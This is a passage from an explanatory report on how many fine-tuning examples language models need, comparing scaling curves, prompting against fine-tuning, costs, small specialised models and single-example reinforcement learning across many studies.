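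Model size mattered here too. In the fits comparing sizes, Llama-3 70B gets about 53% of the mathematics problems right after training on 100 examples, while the 8B model gets 47% right after training on 1,000.

The formula has no upper limit. For the 70B model, it reaches 100% on mathematics at around 30,000 examples, so the true curve must flatten before then. The multi-step result is also uncertain because the test has only 100 questions. After 1,000 examples, the measured score was 36%, while the fitted curve gives 28%. The mathematics result is more reliable. The measured score was 46.5%, against a fitted 48%, and the same upward trend appeared on GSM1k, a newer test that the researchers used to check whether the models had seen the GSM8K questions in pretraining.

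### Format errors and reasoning errors

A rising score could still be compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis if the extra examples only made the model better at formatting its answers. To check this, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers on the mathematics and multi-step tests as errors of format, reasoning or, in mathematics, arithmetic. An answer could have more than one type of error.

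Format errors levelled off by 100 examples. This supports the hypothesis on style, since those examples were enough to teach an unusual layout of sub-questions and answers. Errors in reasoning and arithmetic, however, kept falling up to the full training set. This contradicts the further claim, which Raghavendra and colleagues attribute to the hypothesis, that a few examples bring performance on a task to its limit.

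They also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors. In mathematics, though, the two r² values are 0.98 and 0.93 and come from only a few training levels, so they add little to the evidence from the error counts. The counts also don't show whether the extra examples taught the model to reason or made it apply more reliably what it had learned in pretraining, and the researchers allow for both. In either case, someone buying labels needs a thousand or more.

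### A thousand general examples against a thousand for the task

Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama-3 8B separately on the 1,000 LIMA examples and on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. On GSM8K, the LIMA version answered 14.7% of the questions correctly, and the version tuned on GSM8K answered 46.5% correctly. On multi-step questions, the corresponding scores were 21% and 36%.

GPT-4o then compared the answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA study. On mathematics, it preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the task-specific version in 0.24%, although the task-specific version was right three times as often. Most of the remaining cases had no winner, and the published shares add up to slightly less than 100%. On multi-step questions, the task-specific version was more accurate and also won more often, in 57% of cases against 20% for LIMA.

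Both training sets had 1,000 examples, so this result doesn't show that more examples help, but it strengthens the doubt about the flat curve in the LIMA study, since preference grades can evidently fail to reflect a large difference in accuracy. The mathematics result is an extreme case, because a fluent, chatty answer to a sum looks better than a terse one and the judge evidently did not check the number carefully. For a letter or a travel plan, preference may be the right measure.

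### Adding facts the model never saw

The hypothesis also holds that knowledge comes from pretraining. To test this, Raghavendra and colleagues listed 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training text ends. For each event they wrote a direct question (which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify?) and a question that needs one more step (who is that artist's father?).

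They gave the events to the base model and to a version of it that had first learned to answer multi-step questions from older material that contained none of the new events. Each version received the events either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, next to the question.

| Model | How it got the events | Direct questions right | Two-step questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not at all | 8% | 12% |
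| Base model | Fine-tuning | 65% | 37% |
| Base model | In the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Tuned on multi-step questions | Not at all | 32% | 27% |
| Tuned on multi-step questions | Fine-tuning | 81% | 55% |
| Tuned on multi-step questions | In the prompt | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning added knowledge. The direct questions are only weak evidence of this, because they were also the training prompts and the model could have memorised the answers. The two-step questions were new, and the base model's score on them rose from 12% to 37%.

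Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that earlier training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. When the facts came through fine-tuning, however, the base model gained 25 points on two-step questions and the model with reasoning training gained 28, so the second model's lead was mostly one it already had. The results support the conclusion much better when the facts were in the prompt, where the gains were 22 and 44 points. Invented details remained a major source of error in both models after they had learned the events, so a firm with a hundred new facts would do better to put them in the prompt.

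### The flatter stretch at small sizes

None of the curves so far covers both ends of the range well. Lin and colleagues filled this gap by tuning 30 models on training sets that doubled repeatedly in size, from 200 examples to about 1.6 million. The models had between 100 million and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were English–Chinese translation, summarisation and a mixture of instructions. For each setting, they searched for good hyperparameters and repeated the run three times.

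On a plot with logarithmic scales, a power law with no floor is a straight line. The measured curves began with a flatter stretch, which Lin and colleagues call the pre-power phase, then became steeper and settled into a nearly straight line. The ordinary power law cannot take this shape, because on such a plot its slope never gets steeper. They replaced it with a rectified scaling law,

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

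in which B is a constant that adjusts the starting loss and D_l is the pre-learned data size. It stands for what the model already knew about the task from pretraining, expressed on the same scale as the contribution of the new examples. While D to the power β is small beside D_l, new examples make little proportional difference. Once it is much larger, D_l hardly matters and the formula turns into the ordinary power law. The rectified law has four fitted constants, as many as the law it replaces, and cut the average fitting error from 0.036 to 0.007. *LENSLLM* (2025), a later paper on choosing models to fine-tune, describes the same two phases.

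The first examples lower the loss most per example, even though the curve starts out flat on a logarithmic plot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D_l and B are both 30 and β is 0.5. The reducible loss is then 1.00 with no examples, 0.75 with 100, 0.49 with 1,000, 0.23 with 10,000 and 0.09 with 100,000. The curve gets steeper because going from 100 to 1,000 examples removes 35% of the remaining reducible loss, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 removes 62%. But the first 100 examples lower the loss by 0.25, about as much as the next 900.

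The rectified law also shows why extending an ordinary power law down to a few hundred examples is misleading. As D approaches zero, the ordinary law's predicted loss rises without limit, although the untuned model's loss is finite. The ordinary law therefore makes very small training sets look worse than they are and exaggerates the gain from enlarging them.

The length of the flat stretch depends on the task and the model. It was longest for the mixture of instructions and shortest for summarisation, and stronger models left it sooner. Almost every model had left it by the time its loss fell below 2.2, but Lin and colleagues cannot explain why. A strong recent model on a familiar task may therefore start near the end of the flat stretch. This is an extrapolation, because they tested no models above 7 billion parameters and used only full fine-tuning.

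### Newer models and larger sets

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) extended the curves to 1.2 million examples, with the smallest training set at 316. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, programming and science questions with reasoning written by a stronger model. They chose the training settings separately for each range of sizes, with 13 epochs for the smallest sets and five for the largest, so that the comparison was fair to the small sets.

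| Test | Untuned model | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 15.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 8.0% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench 2023–24, programming | 36.2% | 43.7% | 64.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 24.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| MATH500, easier mathematics | 70.8% | 89.0% | 90.0% |

On the hard mathematics and programming tests, the last twelvefold increase in training data added between 12 and 21 points. On MATH500 it added one point, because the model already solved nearly every problem. On a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, the model trained on the most data scored 10.2%, slightly below the untuned model's 12.7%. The score curves were also less smooth than the loss curves, with dips and jumps that retraining the models did not fully explain.

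The project's previous 7-billion-parameter model, which used about a million examples, scored 60.7% on the 2024 AIME. The new set was only about a fifth larger, so most of the rise to 69.0% must come from better questions and a better model to write the answers.

The same pattern appears in training for agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded task runs and raised its average score on seven tests from 22.8% to 44.8%. A rival model, also tuned from Qwen3-32B but on 264,000 examples, averaged 40.9%. More data from the team's own process kept helping, but in the largest runs, reusing their few best sources brought diminishing returns and they had to add new ones.

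For general instruction tuning, *Infinity Instruct* (2025) reports steady improvement with more examples on both conversation and knowledge tests. The small sets held the examples with the highest quality scores, so each addition was rated lower, yet the average test score still rose. This is evidence against an early plateau. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the LIMA study itself found that smaller models need more examples.

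For someone with a few thousand labels, the most useful recent result covers 1,000 to 6,000 examples. In *DS²-INSTRUCT*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter model write training examples for seven specialised tests in fields such as finance, medicine and logic. Mistral-7B's scores rose throughout that range on all three tests they tracked, and were still rising at 6,000. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 6,000 examples raised its average over the seven tests from 9.7% to 37.8%, and that of the stronger Qwen2.5-7B from 48.9% to 55.0%.

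Mistral's big jump is partly due to its low starting score. GPQA, one of the seven benchmarks, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%. Untuned Mistral scored 8.6%, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a usable form, and the tuned model reached only 30.2%. But learning the format can't easily explain the continued rise between 1,000 and 6,000 examples if its benefit levels off as early as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Mistral averaged between 20% and 30% when tuned on 6,000 examples written in other ways, so here too the kind of example mattered about as much as the number.

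### New questions or more answers

When a model writes the training responses, researchers can enlarge a dataset by collecting new questions or by having the model answer the existing ones again. In Guha and colleagues' experiments with 31,600 examples, using up to 16 answers per question worked about as well as using more questions.

For *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 write up to 32 correct answers to each of 1,833 mathematics questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.3% on the test questions after training on one answer per question and 38.6% after training on 32. The gains per answer shrank as the number of answers grew, and the scores fitted a curve with a ceiling, derived from the rectified law. They attribute the shrinking gains to later answers mainly repeating the useful steps in a solution, most of which appear in the first few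 answers.

At equal numbers of examples, new questions and repeated answers worked about equally well for mathematics when the total was small, but new questions worked better as it grew. For physics, the largest pool of questions gave the best results throughout. For a mixed collection of science and engineering questions, the advantage of new questions grew with every increase in the number of examples. Two datasets of 30,000 examples can therefore differ greatly in how many distinct questions they contain, and even if results improve as new questions are added, they may not improve when old ones are reworded.

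### What the rise means for small sets

Small datasets can still be useful even when accuracy keeps rising with more examples. On the fitted curves for Llama-3 8B, 1,000 examples give about 80% of the mathematics accuracy of 5,000, and over 90% of the programming accuracy. Under a power law, the earliest examples improve accuracy the most, so the first thousand can account for most of the improvement even if the hundred-thousandth still helps a little.

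Fine-tuning on a very small dataset can make a model worse. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B to generate the questions for a system that extracts facts from text, using 10%, 20%, 30% and 100% of four datasets. On the two datasets with 5,000 examples, 10% of the data was enough to beat the untuned model. The other two had 620 and 2,200 examples, and tuning on 10% of them, about 60 and 220 examples, made the model worse. Its performance recovered as the researchers added data, and it beat the untuned model when trained on the full sets. They suspect forgetting caused the initial drop. Sun and colleagues saw something similar when training on a hundred reasoning traces lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score. In these results, the harm occurred with tens to low hundreds of examples, but they don't establish a safe minimum because the datasets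 differ in difficulty as well as size.

A team that already has a thousand good examples has the strongest case for adding more when answers are either right or wrong and new labels are cheap. Another four thousand examples would raise Llama-3 8B's score from about 48% to 59% in school mathematics, but by less than three points in programming. If an expert has to write each label, the cost is hard to justify for the programming gain.

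The curves are also little help in deciding whether to fine-tune at all, because neither set compares fine-tuning with putting several labelled examples in the prompt, which a user with a few dozen labels could do instead. Raghavendra and colleagues tested their models without worked examples in the prompt so that any improvement would come from training alone, and Xu and colleagues used an untuned model without examples as their baseline.

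## The case for prompting or a smaller model instead

A user with 50 labelled examples can paste them into the prompt of a capable model and have a working system the same afternoon. This takes no training hardware, and the model keeps its existing abilities because its parameters don't change. If a firm's rules change, the user can edit the prompt, and the next answer can follow the new rules. The user can also switch to a better model on the day it comes out, whereas a fine-tuned adapter works only with the model it was trained for.

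Someone who does want to train a model can tune a much smaller one on the same labels. The smaller model costs far less to run, and it may be just as accurate for a job such as sorting messages into categories. The argument is that tuning a large model on a few labels requires the work of training and still leaves the expense of running a large model. Whether this argument holds depends on how the methods compare when trained or prompted with the same labels.

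### Giving both methods the same model

The best-known early comparison, by Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), favoured tuning. For *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, they tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 20 to 70 examples of each of nine tasks. Their recipe, T-Few, trains only a set of multipliers on the model's internal activations. The tuned model scored 72.4%, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and the examples in its prompt, scored 66.6%. On 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, tuned T0 scored 75.8%, GPT-3 62.7% and a human baseline 73.5%.

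But comparing a fine-tuned T0 with a prompted GPT-3 can't establish which method makes better use of examples, because the models differ too. T0 had already been trained on a large mixture of tasks, and it scored 66.9% on the nine test tasks without any examples, about the same as GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning T0 on the examples added 5.5 points. Putting them in T0's prompt instead lowered its score, so T0 may just be bad at using examples that way.

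Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed this problem by using the same models for both methods. They gave seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 examples each, either in the prompt or as training data. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The methods did about equally well on new cases from the same dataset. A harder test was designed to expose models that rely on shared words. On this test, fine-tuning beat prompting at 6.7 billion parameters by 12 points with one training dataset and 9 with another. The leads were 11 and 8 points at 13 billion parameters, and there was no significant difference at 30 billion.

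Prompting thus caught up as the models grew, which supports the sceptic, since today's models are far more capable than OPT. But a tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did about as well as a prompted one with 30 billion. Mosbach and colleagues report in a poster that the findings also hold for Pythia, another model family, and for tuning with LoRA.

### Hundreds of examples in the prompt

OPT accepted only 2,048 tokens at a time, too few for 32 examples from one of the datasets. By 2024 some models accepted prompts long enough for hundreds of examples, and researchers began to test "many-shot" prompting. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) describes the early many-shot methods as comparable to fine-tuning. However, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that adding examples stopped improving some models' results a little before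 the prompt was full.

How much a long prompt helps depends on how the model has to use the examples. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 long-context models on two groups of tasks. On tasks that a model could do by finding the most similar examples and copying how they were handled, the best models did well with up to 64,000 tokens. On tasks that required learning from all the examples together, many models got much worse at only 16,000. If each example takes 400 tokens, those limits are 160 and 40 examples. Newer models may handle longer prompts, but a user whose labels follow a rule that no single example reveals should test a long prompt before relying on it.

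### Following instructions from a prompt

A prompt can also turn a base model into an assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing some rules and three carefully written answers, and reported that it beat tuning on strong base models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

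| Base model | URIAL prompt, first turn | Developer's tuned version, first turn | URIAL prompt, second turn | Developer's tuned version, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |

The prompt scored about as well as the older tuned models on the first turn, but well below the newer ones. This is little evidence about small datasets, because the developers had tuned their versions with far more data and often with human preferences as well. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, using from 3 to 4,000. With high-quality examples, the first-turn scores were almost identical. The Decoder's *In-context learning proves competitive with LLM fine-tuning when data is scarce*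 reports that the two methods performed similarly with up to 50 examples. In a related experiment, the benefit of adding examples to the prompt levelled off after 10 to 30.

On the second turn, tuning was clearly better than prompting, and the prompted models did worse than they did with no examples. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the prompted models imitate the examples too closely. Part of the problem is that the original URIAL examples stop after one answer, which is easy to fix. Rewriting them as two-turn conversations raised Llama-3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44.

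With the temperature set to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, untuned Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. The model already had most of the ability to answer, much as Zhou and colleagues would expect. But bad examples can do great harm. Llama-3.1 8B scored 7.81 with six good examples and 2.13 when the researchers paired each question with the answer to another, so someone who chooses prompting to save effort still has to check the labels.

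### Comparisons from 2026

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that many earlier comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting were unfair to one method. Some that favoured fine-tuning used different model sizes or unequal numbers of examples, while some that favoured prompting had tuned the model for only one to five epochs.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave both methods the same 1 to 1,024 examples, as far as each model's context window allowed. The examples were strings from artificial languages, which no model could have seen in pretraining. To test what a model had learned, they checked whether it assigned a higher probability to valid new strings than to strings with one token added, removed or replaced. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

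After full fine-tuning on 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. Prompting with at most 32 examples gave average scores from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. At around 7 billion parameters, prompting came close to tuning in Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama-2. In most other models, tuning scored much higher, and the gap grew with the number of examples. When the researchers changed some of the grammar rules between training and testing, tuning and prompting did equally well, but both worked only for the smallest change.

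A Qwen model's prompted score also fell sharply when the researchers wrote the same grammar in tokens that were rare in its pretraining data, while its tuned score changed much less. Tuning may therefore suit data full of unusual codes better. The main gap in this evidence is that Ghosh and colleagues did not test LoRA, models above 13 billion parameters or instruction-tuned models, although a sceptic of fine-tuning would normally prompt a large instruction-tuned model.

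In a second experiment, reported in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3 8B pairs of numbers below 100, each labelled "Baz" or "Rud" according to which side of a hidden line it fell on. With up to 200 examples per label, prompting and fine-tuning were about equally accurate throughout, but they made different mistakes. The prompted model tended to favour lines that separate pairs by which number is larger. When its examples strictly alternated between the two labels, it ignored the numbers and gave every new case whichever label came next in the pattern. Shuffling the examples avoids this.

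A prompted Llama-3 model matched fine-tuning on number pairs, but its model family ranked last when prompted on artificial grammars. Success at learning one task from a prompt therefore seems to be a poor guide to success at another. Confavreux and colleagues also found that several newer and larger models did worse than Llama-3 8B on the same task. They cite 2025 work by Lampinen and colleagues in which prompted models generalised better than tuned ones on a range of tasks, though extra training data and regularisation sometimes let the tuned models catch up.

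Fine-tuning and prompting can also be combined by training a model with labelled examples in its context. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this with four open models on translation, database queries and semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal commands. Models trained with random examples later gained little when the prompt included a closely related example. Models trained only with examples similar to the input tended to copy their labels, and did worse on inputs unlike anything in the labelled set. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples fixed both problems. A team that has tuned a model can therefore still benefit from including relevant examples in the prompt.

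### When training becomes cheaper

When the methods are equally accurate, a firm can choose between them on cost. If it has 500 examples of 400 tokens each, putting them all in the prompt adds 200,000 tokens to every query, whereas it pays for training once.

Fine-tuning can be compared with putting all the examples in every prompt by estimating the computation each requires. By the rule of thumb Liu and colleagues use, a model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. Training on the examples for E epochs therefore takes as much computation as reading them in 3E prompts. With three epochs, the computation spent on prompting matches that spent on training after nine queries, and with LIMA's 15 epochs, after 45. These numbers do not depend on the size of the model or the number of examples. The estimate somewhat favours prompting because it leaves out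 the part of the computation that grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Caching reduces the computing that prompted examples require, because the provider stores the model's intermediate results for the examples and reuses them for later queries. Liu and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 with prompted examples needed over 1,000 times as much computing per answer as tuned T0. Caching could remove only the factor of about 40 that came from the examples, since the rest came from GPT-3's size and design. The stored results also take up memory. For GPT-3, 32 examples of 512 tokens would have needed 144 gigabytes, although newer models store much less per token.

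Comparing the options by price gives a different result from comparing them by computation, because training involves more than the training run. The table below assumes, for illustration, round prices of $1 per million prompt tokens, $0.10 per million cached tokens and $5 per million training tokens. At these prices, three epochs cost $3. The last column assumes that software selects the ten examples most similar to each query and sends only those.

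| What tuning has to pay back | All 500 examples, $0.20 a query | All 500, cached, $0.02 a query | Ten similar examples, $0.004 a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training run, $3 | 15 queries | about 140 queries | 750 queries |
| The run and $500 of staff time | about 2,500 queries | about 25,000 queries | about 126,000 queries |
| A dedicated server at $2 an hour | 240 queries a day | 2,400 queries a day | 12,000 queries a day |

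The cost of tuning depends mainly on the staff time needed to set up and test the model and on whether it needs its own server, since the training run costs little. A hospital department with a few hundred queries a week would take over a year to recover $500 spent on tuning if it caches the examples in its prompt, and it would probably have changed its instructions by then. A company with a hundred thousand queries a day would start saving money almost immediately after tuning, even compared with using the ten-example prompt, but it would have to pay for training and testing again each time the rules changed.

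### A small tuned model against a large prompted one

A firm with that much traffic might do better still with a smaller model. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many labels such a model needs. They tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which have little more than 100 million parameters, on growing shares of eight datasets and compared the results with those of prompted models such as GPT-4o mini, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They also tuned Flan-T5, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on the same tasks, using LoRA for the last two. The table gives the number of labels at which the best small model overtook the best model of each other kind.

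| Task | Prompted, no examples | Prompted with examples | Flan-T5, Mistral or Zephyr, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2 classes | 350 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| Same meaning or not, 2 classes | 350 | 375 | 750 |
| Grammatical or not, 2 classes | 350 | 500 | 1,800 |
| Yes-or-no questions, 2 classes | 4,250 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| News topic, 4 classes | 40 | 300 | 2,500 |
| Type of question, 6 classes | 30 | 250 | 200 |
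| User's intent, 7 classes | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Encyclopedia topic, 14 classes | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that a small model needs about 100 labels on average to match a prompted one, but that figure pools strong and weak models. Against the best model with examples in its prompt, the median in the table is about 340 labels, and two of the tasks need thousands. On three of the eight datasets, the small model's lead over the prompted one never exceeded the variation between runs.

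Small models need the fewest labels on tasks with several classes. Sorting messages by topic, for example, depends largely on vocabulary, whereas deciding whether a passage answers a question takes more of the language understanding that a large model already has from pretraining. A prompted model of late 2026 would probably be harder to beat than the ones in this comparison.

With only ten labels, the models in the last column came close to the scores they reached with the full datasets, and they generally beat the prompted models. Tuning a larger model was therefore the most accurate of the three options for yes-or-no decisions with tens or hundreds of labels. But the group includes a small version of Flan-T5, so a model did not always need seven billion parameters to do this well.

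Tuning can also make a fairly small model useful for work that it mostly fails at untuned. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, tuned two models of the 4-billion-parameter class to write loop invariants, statements that hold on every pass through a program's loop and that checking software needs to prove the program correct. Tuning raised the share of 472 test programs verified from 8.1% to 50.8% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 9.3% to 53.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. Letting the untuned Gemma model reason at length before answering raised its share to only 26.7%. These gains are over each model's untuned version, so they do not show that a tuned 4-billion-parameter model beats a large prompted one.

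Even so, King and Koutavas argue for a small model because the code never leaves the user's machine and no provider can withdraw the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from its API in 2026, so nobody can repeat the early experiments that used it for this task.

### Other uses for the same labels

One labelled example can also yield many training examples. King and Koutavas started with programs that had correct invariants and automatically damaged the invariants, for instance by dropping a clause or shifting a bound by one. They ran each damaged version through checking software, which confirmed that it failed and gave an error message. In each resulting training example, the model is given the broken invariant and the error message and has to produce the correct invariant. The method requires software that can check whether an output is correct, which does not exist for most writing tasks.

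A checkable answer can also provide the reward for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. The label then needs only the final answer, without a worked solution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on a single mathematics problem, which it attempted 1,024 times at each step.

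| Average over six mathematics tests | Untrained | One problem | Four problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 19.8% |

Training the Qwen model on one problem gave most of the benefit of training it on 1,209. The problem was an easy one about wind pressure on a sail, and a smaller Qwen model could already reliably do every step except the final cube root. The supplied answer, 12.8, was slightly off; the correct value is about 12.7.

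Training on one problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, but much of that gain had little to do with mathematics. A later abstract of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* attributes all but 8.6 points of it to the model learning to format its answers correctly. The score still reached 64.4% when Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with an absurd one, 929725, and 63.4% when they removed the reward and trained the model only to vary its output.

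The small gain for Llama suggests that the method works mainly when the model has already acquired the ability in pretraining. The method also reduces only the number of labels needed. The best MATH500 result with the wind problem took 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. The researchers had picked that problem by first training on all 1,209 problems, although most of the other single problems they tried also raised the score by about 30 points.

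## Which abilities need few examples and which need many

Fine-tuning examples can teach a model to follow an output format, use an ability it already has, perform a new skill, or recall new facts. The number needed depends largely on which of these the model has to learn. Much of the disagreement over whether a thousand examples are enough comes from assuming that all four need the same amount of data.

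A format is the form an answer must take, such as only the number of a multiple-choice option. Access means reliable use of something the model has already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked a base model for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. It sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, so it had some knowledge of the fact but did not use it reliably. When they asked where Benedict is, it never gave the expected answer, Hubbard County, so an example with that answer would teach it a new fact. A new skill is a procedure the model can't carry out with any prompt, such as checking a lease against a firm's unpublished rules.

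A thousand examples could be plenty to make a model use a method it already knows but far too few to teach it a new one. It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a model lacks a method or knows it but doesn't use it.

### General, mathematical and coding ability

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, compared three abilities directly. They tuned LLaMA models separately on chatbot conversations, solutions to school mathematics problems, and programming exercises, using each full dataset and fractions of it down to 1/256. The table omits results for the quarter-sized sets and the 13-billion-parameter model.

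| Ability and test | Examples | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 336 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| | 1,344 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| | 5,378 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| | 86,060 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 430 | 12.7% | 29.2% |
| | 1,720 | 22.7% | 44.6% |
| | 6,883 | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| | 110,142 | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Programming, HumanEval | 78 | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| | 312 | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| | 1,251 | 12.2% | 22.0% |
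| | 20,022 | 18.4% | 26.8% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that general ability levels off after about a thousand examples, while mathematics and programming keep improving. The levelling off is clear for the 33-billion-parameter model, which gained 3.7 points when the training set grew from 336 to 1,344 conversations but only 0.6 from a further 64-fold increase. It is less clear for the smaller model, which gained 1.1 points from the first increase and 0.8 after that. With 336 conversations, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so a set only a few times smaller than LIMA's can be too small.

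Increasing the number of mathematics examples from 6,883 to 110,142 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 13 points and the larger model's by only three. The apparent need for many mathematics examples is therefore partly due to testing small models from 2023, which had more left to learn. The collection also has only about 7,500 distinct questions, so the largest sets mostly add new solutions to the same questions. The programming scores are less precise because HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the two smaller models' scores rose unevenly.

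In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 200,000 to 2 million Chinese instructions and had ChatGPT grade its answers to 12 types of request. Brainstorming was best with 200,000 examples, translation was already good at that point, and rewriting was good with 600,000. Writing tasks such as emails and articles stopped improving at about a million. Extraction, classification, summarising and question answering were still improving at 2 million. Mathematics, code and step-by-step reasoning improved up to a million and then stopped improving, with performance still poor.

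The two studies reached different results on mathematics, probably because their training solutions differed in quality. Ji and colleagues used answers written by ChatGPT and suspect that its mistakes limited their model's performance, whereas Dong's team used solutions that had been filtered for correct final answers. Mistakes may do less harm to a stronger model, since the s1 team succeeded with traces that were often wrong. Ji's results also provide little evidence about small datasets, as even the smallest set was 200 times the size of LIMA's.

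Later work on reasoning is divided too. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the structure and quality of examples matter more than their number, and that adding more sometimes hurts. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) reports steady gains on tests that require both knowledge and reasoning as the number of examples grows from 1,000 to 10,000, with no levelling off at 500,000. Both can be right, because extra examples may still help, though less than better ones.

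Fine-tuning does not have to teach the reasoning if reinforcement learning follows. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model learned the structure of an answer from a minimal set of examples that showed only that structure, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The researchers expect larger models to need even less preparation, but they tested only the small one.

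### Familiar tasks in an unfamiliar format

Many business tasks are easier than competition mathematics. Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (*Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, 2024) tuned two Japanese models of about 7 billion parameters on 1, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 sentences. The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how similar two sentences are, finding an answer in a passage, answering common-sense questions and judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable.

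On four of the five tasks, training on 10,000 sentences gave only slightly better scores than training on 1,000. For rating similarity, 100 sentences repeated ten times were enough. In reading comprehension, even one or ten sentences helped when repeated to make a total of 1,000.

On the common-sense test, StableLM-ja-7B-inst, one of the two models, chose the right option out of five 20.5% of the time without such training, which is about chance. It scored the same when software forced it to choose a valid option, so invalid replies weren't the main problem. After training on the full set of roughly 9,000 questions, it scored 92.9%. The test questions were new, so the model must have had most of the relevant knowledge already. It apparently had to learn to connect that knowledge with the label of an option.

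The exception was grammatical acceptability. A model that accepts every sentence scores 83.9% on that test, and after training on the full set the two models scored only 85.1% and 83.4%. Sakai and colleagues are unsure why, but they note that the labels came from linguists, whose judgements can differ from other people's. If they differ here, the models had to learn from the examples a criterion that ordinary text does not reveal, as they would with a firm's private rules.

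A newer model shows the same early gains on a harder extraction task. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information. Training on a tenth of the data improved its performance greatly, and a quarter made it competitive with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding the rest brought only modest gains, even though the F1 score with a quarter of the data was still just 57.8% for overlapping information and 47.9% for conflicting information.

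### Style without knowledge

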